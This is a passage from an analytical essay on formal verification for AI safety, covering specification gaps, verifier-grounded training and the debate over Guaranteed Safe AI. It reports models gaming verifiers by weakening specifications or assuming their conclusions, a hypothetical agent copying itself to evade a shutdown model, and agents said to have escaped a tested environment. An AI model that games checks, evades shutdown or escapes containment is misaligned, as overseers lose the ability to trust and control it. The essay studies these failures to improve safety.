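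The argument assumes that programmers are trying to build a working system and meet the specification along the way. This assumption doesn't hold for a search that generates candidates until one passes. Suppose one candidate in a million is correct, and one in a thousand is wrong but passes because of a gap in the specification. A search that stops at the first candidate that passes will return a wrong one 99.9 per cent of the time, while the programmers, using the same specification, deliver a wrong component about 1 per cent of the time. Fonseca and colleagues make the related point that the correctness of verification tools matters even more if the programmer is an adversary.

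AI models fall somewhere between these two cases, because they have learned from programs that people wrote to be useful. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. They then inspected five successful solutions for each combination of programming language and source. About 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. In Dafny, the models gave trivial solutions to weak specifications, which Bursuc and colleagues consider legitimate because the solutions satisfied the specifications.

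Weak specifications are easier to meet, so they are probably more common among these successes than in the benchmark as a whole. GPT-5 solved 38 per cent of one set of Lean tasks, which had weaker specifications, and 18 per cent of the other Lean tasks, though the two sets also differed in other ways. The share of weak specifications among successes is the one that matters to someone who receives a verified program.

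Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often errors get through both layers. In their system, one AI agent writes a specification, another writes the program, and a third works on the proof. The system releases a program only if the proof succeeds and the program's guarantee refers to the specification. Still, 11.5 per cent of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8 per cent on another. All the agents used the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they may have misread tasks in the same way. Some failures may come from faulty tests or from translating the programs into another language.

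Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. They also reproduced an earlier method whose programs passed the verifier 99.1 per cent of the time on one benchmark, and found that 94.7 per cent of those programs had no condition on their output. The example in the models' instructions also lacked such a condition, and the omissions were not a deliberate attempt to exploit the verifier.

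*SWE-Proof* directly tests whether a model's mistakes in specifications and in code are independent. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both a specification and a repair for each of 500 software faults. AI auditors then judged the specifications without seeing the repairs. Where the repair had failed the project's tests, 92 per cent of the specifications failed the audit, compared with 51 per cent where the repair had passed. If the mistakes were independent, the two figures would be about equal. They imply that the model got both wrong on about 14 per cent of the tasks, compared with the 9 per cent expected under independence. Difficult tasks presumably cause both kinds of mistake.

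These specifications usually went wrong by correctly describing some of the functions that needed repair but leaving out others, much as D3 describes the agent but not its copies. Writing and verifying its own specification did not help the model repair more faults. When *SWE-Proof* supplied a correct one, the success rate rose from 85 to 95 per cent, partly because the model could see from it which functions to change. A proof is therefore still valuable protection when the specification is right, but a specification that the model writes for itself adds much less.

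Training puts more pressure on a specification than a handful of attempts does. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, rewarded models for passing a verifier and had to block several shortcuts. A model could weaken what the program must guarantee, exclude difficult inputs, or tell the verifier to assume what it was supposed to prove. Their scoring makes each shortcut worse than an honest failure:

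| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Proof that assumes its conclusion | −2 or less |

With this scoring, the success rate on new Dafny tasks rose from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) similarly reports that repairing programs with a verifier's feedback helped only when the method stopped models from deleting requirements.

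These safeguards keep a specification from changing, but they do not fix the gaps it already has. Ma and colleagues take the given specification as correct, so a model that found a gap would get full credit for exploiting it. Their trained model met all the formal specifications in the held-out part of *SWE-Proof*. When it also had to repair the original software, 72.5 per cent of the repairs passed the projects' own tests. The other repairs may have failed because of gaps in the specifications or because the model made mistakes in carrying the verified code over to the real project, so the failure rate does not measure specification gaps alone.

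Checks for trivial specifications would catch few of the faults that remain after training. *Re:Form* (2025) examines 115 failures by a small model trained with reinforcement learning to write Dafny programs. Sixty had specifications that were too weak, and only four had trivial ones. The weak specifications often verified easily and failed only when compared with a reference specification. Agarwal and colleagues describe an ordinary-looking example in which a specification should have required pairs of numbers with no common factor but only ruled out pairs in which both numbers were even, so it accepted 3 and 6.

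Designers who searched for an agent that met a safety definition could at least settle the definition in advance, but its gaps would remain. These studies exposed such gaps with hidden tests and reference specifications, which have no obvious counterpart for an advanced agent. As a partial substitute, designers could keep some sanity properties out of the search and check them only afterwards. Ma and colleagues do something similar when they train models to write proofs. They hide intermediate steps of a known proof from the model and test whether its own proof establishes them. The sanity properties would best come from people who did not write the definition, as with IronFleet's counter test.

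### The debate over Guaranteed Safe AI

The guarantees in Dalrymple and colleagues' Guaranteed Safe AI programme depend on both a safety specification and a world model. Their case for the programme begins with the limits of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. By contrast, better engineering theory made bridges much safer. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate later fell below 0.4 per cent per decade.

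They want the specification to express limits on risk that society has agreed on. They also want the world model to cover every effect of the AI system that bears on those limits, and to include too much rather than too little. They accept that "harm" and "cause" are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once. That would add protection only to the extent that the specifications had different faults. Adding more specifications would not help with a fault they all shared, such as leaving out copies of the agent.

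Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks its advocates often claim too much. The main objection is that a world model and a verifier only move the problem, because developers must then convince others that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer them to spend the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not happen.

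One of Hatfield-Dodds's examples is a proposal that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Such a proof would require far more biology than anyone knows. The same objection applies to the specification, since somebody would first have to define "safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds is more in favour of using AI to write verified software, but does not think it can replace work on the safety of AI agents. Anyone can turn a software tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer.

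Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes the same point using the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had verified that its onboard software was free of certain internal errors, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that the software would keep running if a transistor failed. Dickson expects proofs about AI systems to cover only simplified descriptions of the world, at best over short periods, and says they would need detailed data about the world's starting state. Dickson would find the programme more reasonable if its proponents promised only rough estimates of failure rates.

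*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers both critics. It accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model that allows any temperature below 50 does not predict the temperature, but it is correct as long as the real temperature stays in that range. If a model allows everything that can really happen, anything engineers prove about all its possible runs is also true in reality. Such a model also does not need complete data about the starting state.

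The reply adds a second safeguard in case the model is wrong. If a monitor detects something the model does not allow, it hands control to a simpler, more cautious system. The reply also argues that a guarantee need not be either completely certain or a rough estimate, because a proof can establish that the probability of overheating is at most 1 per cent. Guarantees that cover only a short period can be useful too. For example, engineers might prove only that, over the next few steps, the AI system will not enter a state from which the backup system could not recover.

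These answers work best for quantities that the modellers thought to include. Even a generous range for every variable in the shutdown model would not cover the agent that copies itself, because the model has no variable for copies. A monitor that watched the same variables would record that the agent halted as predicted. A model can also be too cautious. If it allows an environment in which disaster follows whatever the agent does, no agent can pass, just as including "hell" made every policy's guaranteed value zero.

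Kang and Kim agree with Hatfield-Dodds that a safety proof moves the remaining risk elsewhere, including to the definitions and the model, but they draw a different conclusion. They argue that only a proof can establish that a program has no exploitable flaw, because no number of passed tests can. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents combined several previously unknown flaws to escape from an environment that the company had tested and validated.

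Moving the problem from the system to the specification and the world model is an improvement if those are easier to check. Fonseca and colleagues observe that a specification is often smaller and simpler than the program, which makes it easier to inspect. But this isn't always so. The repairs behind *SWE-Proof* change 14 lines of code on average, while its specifications have a median length of 117 lines, according to Ma and colleagues. Almost any specification would be shorter than an AI system with billions of parameters, but the world model might be long.

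Threat modelling has the same weakness as a world model, because somebody has to think of what could go wrong. A formal model does give critics something definite to examine. Because Soares and colleagues had written utility indifference as a formula, they could prove that it permits machinery nobody can stop, which they could not have proved from a list of concerns in plain English. But they had to add the machinery to the model themselves, since the first version left it out.
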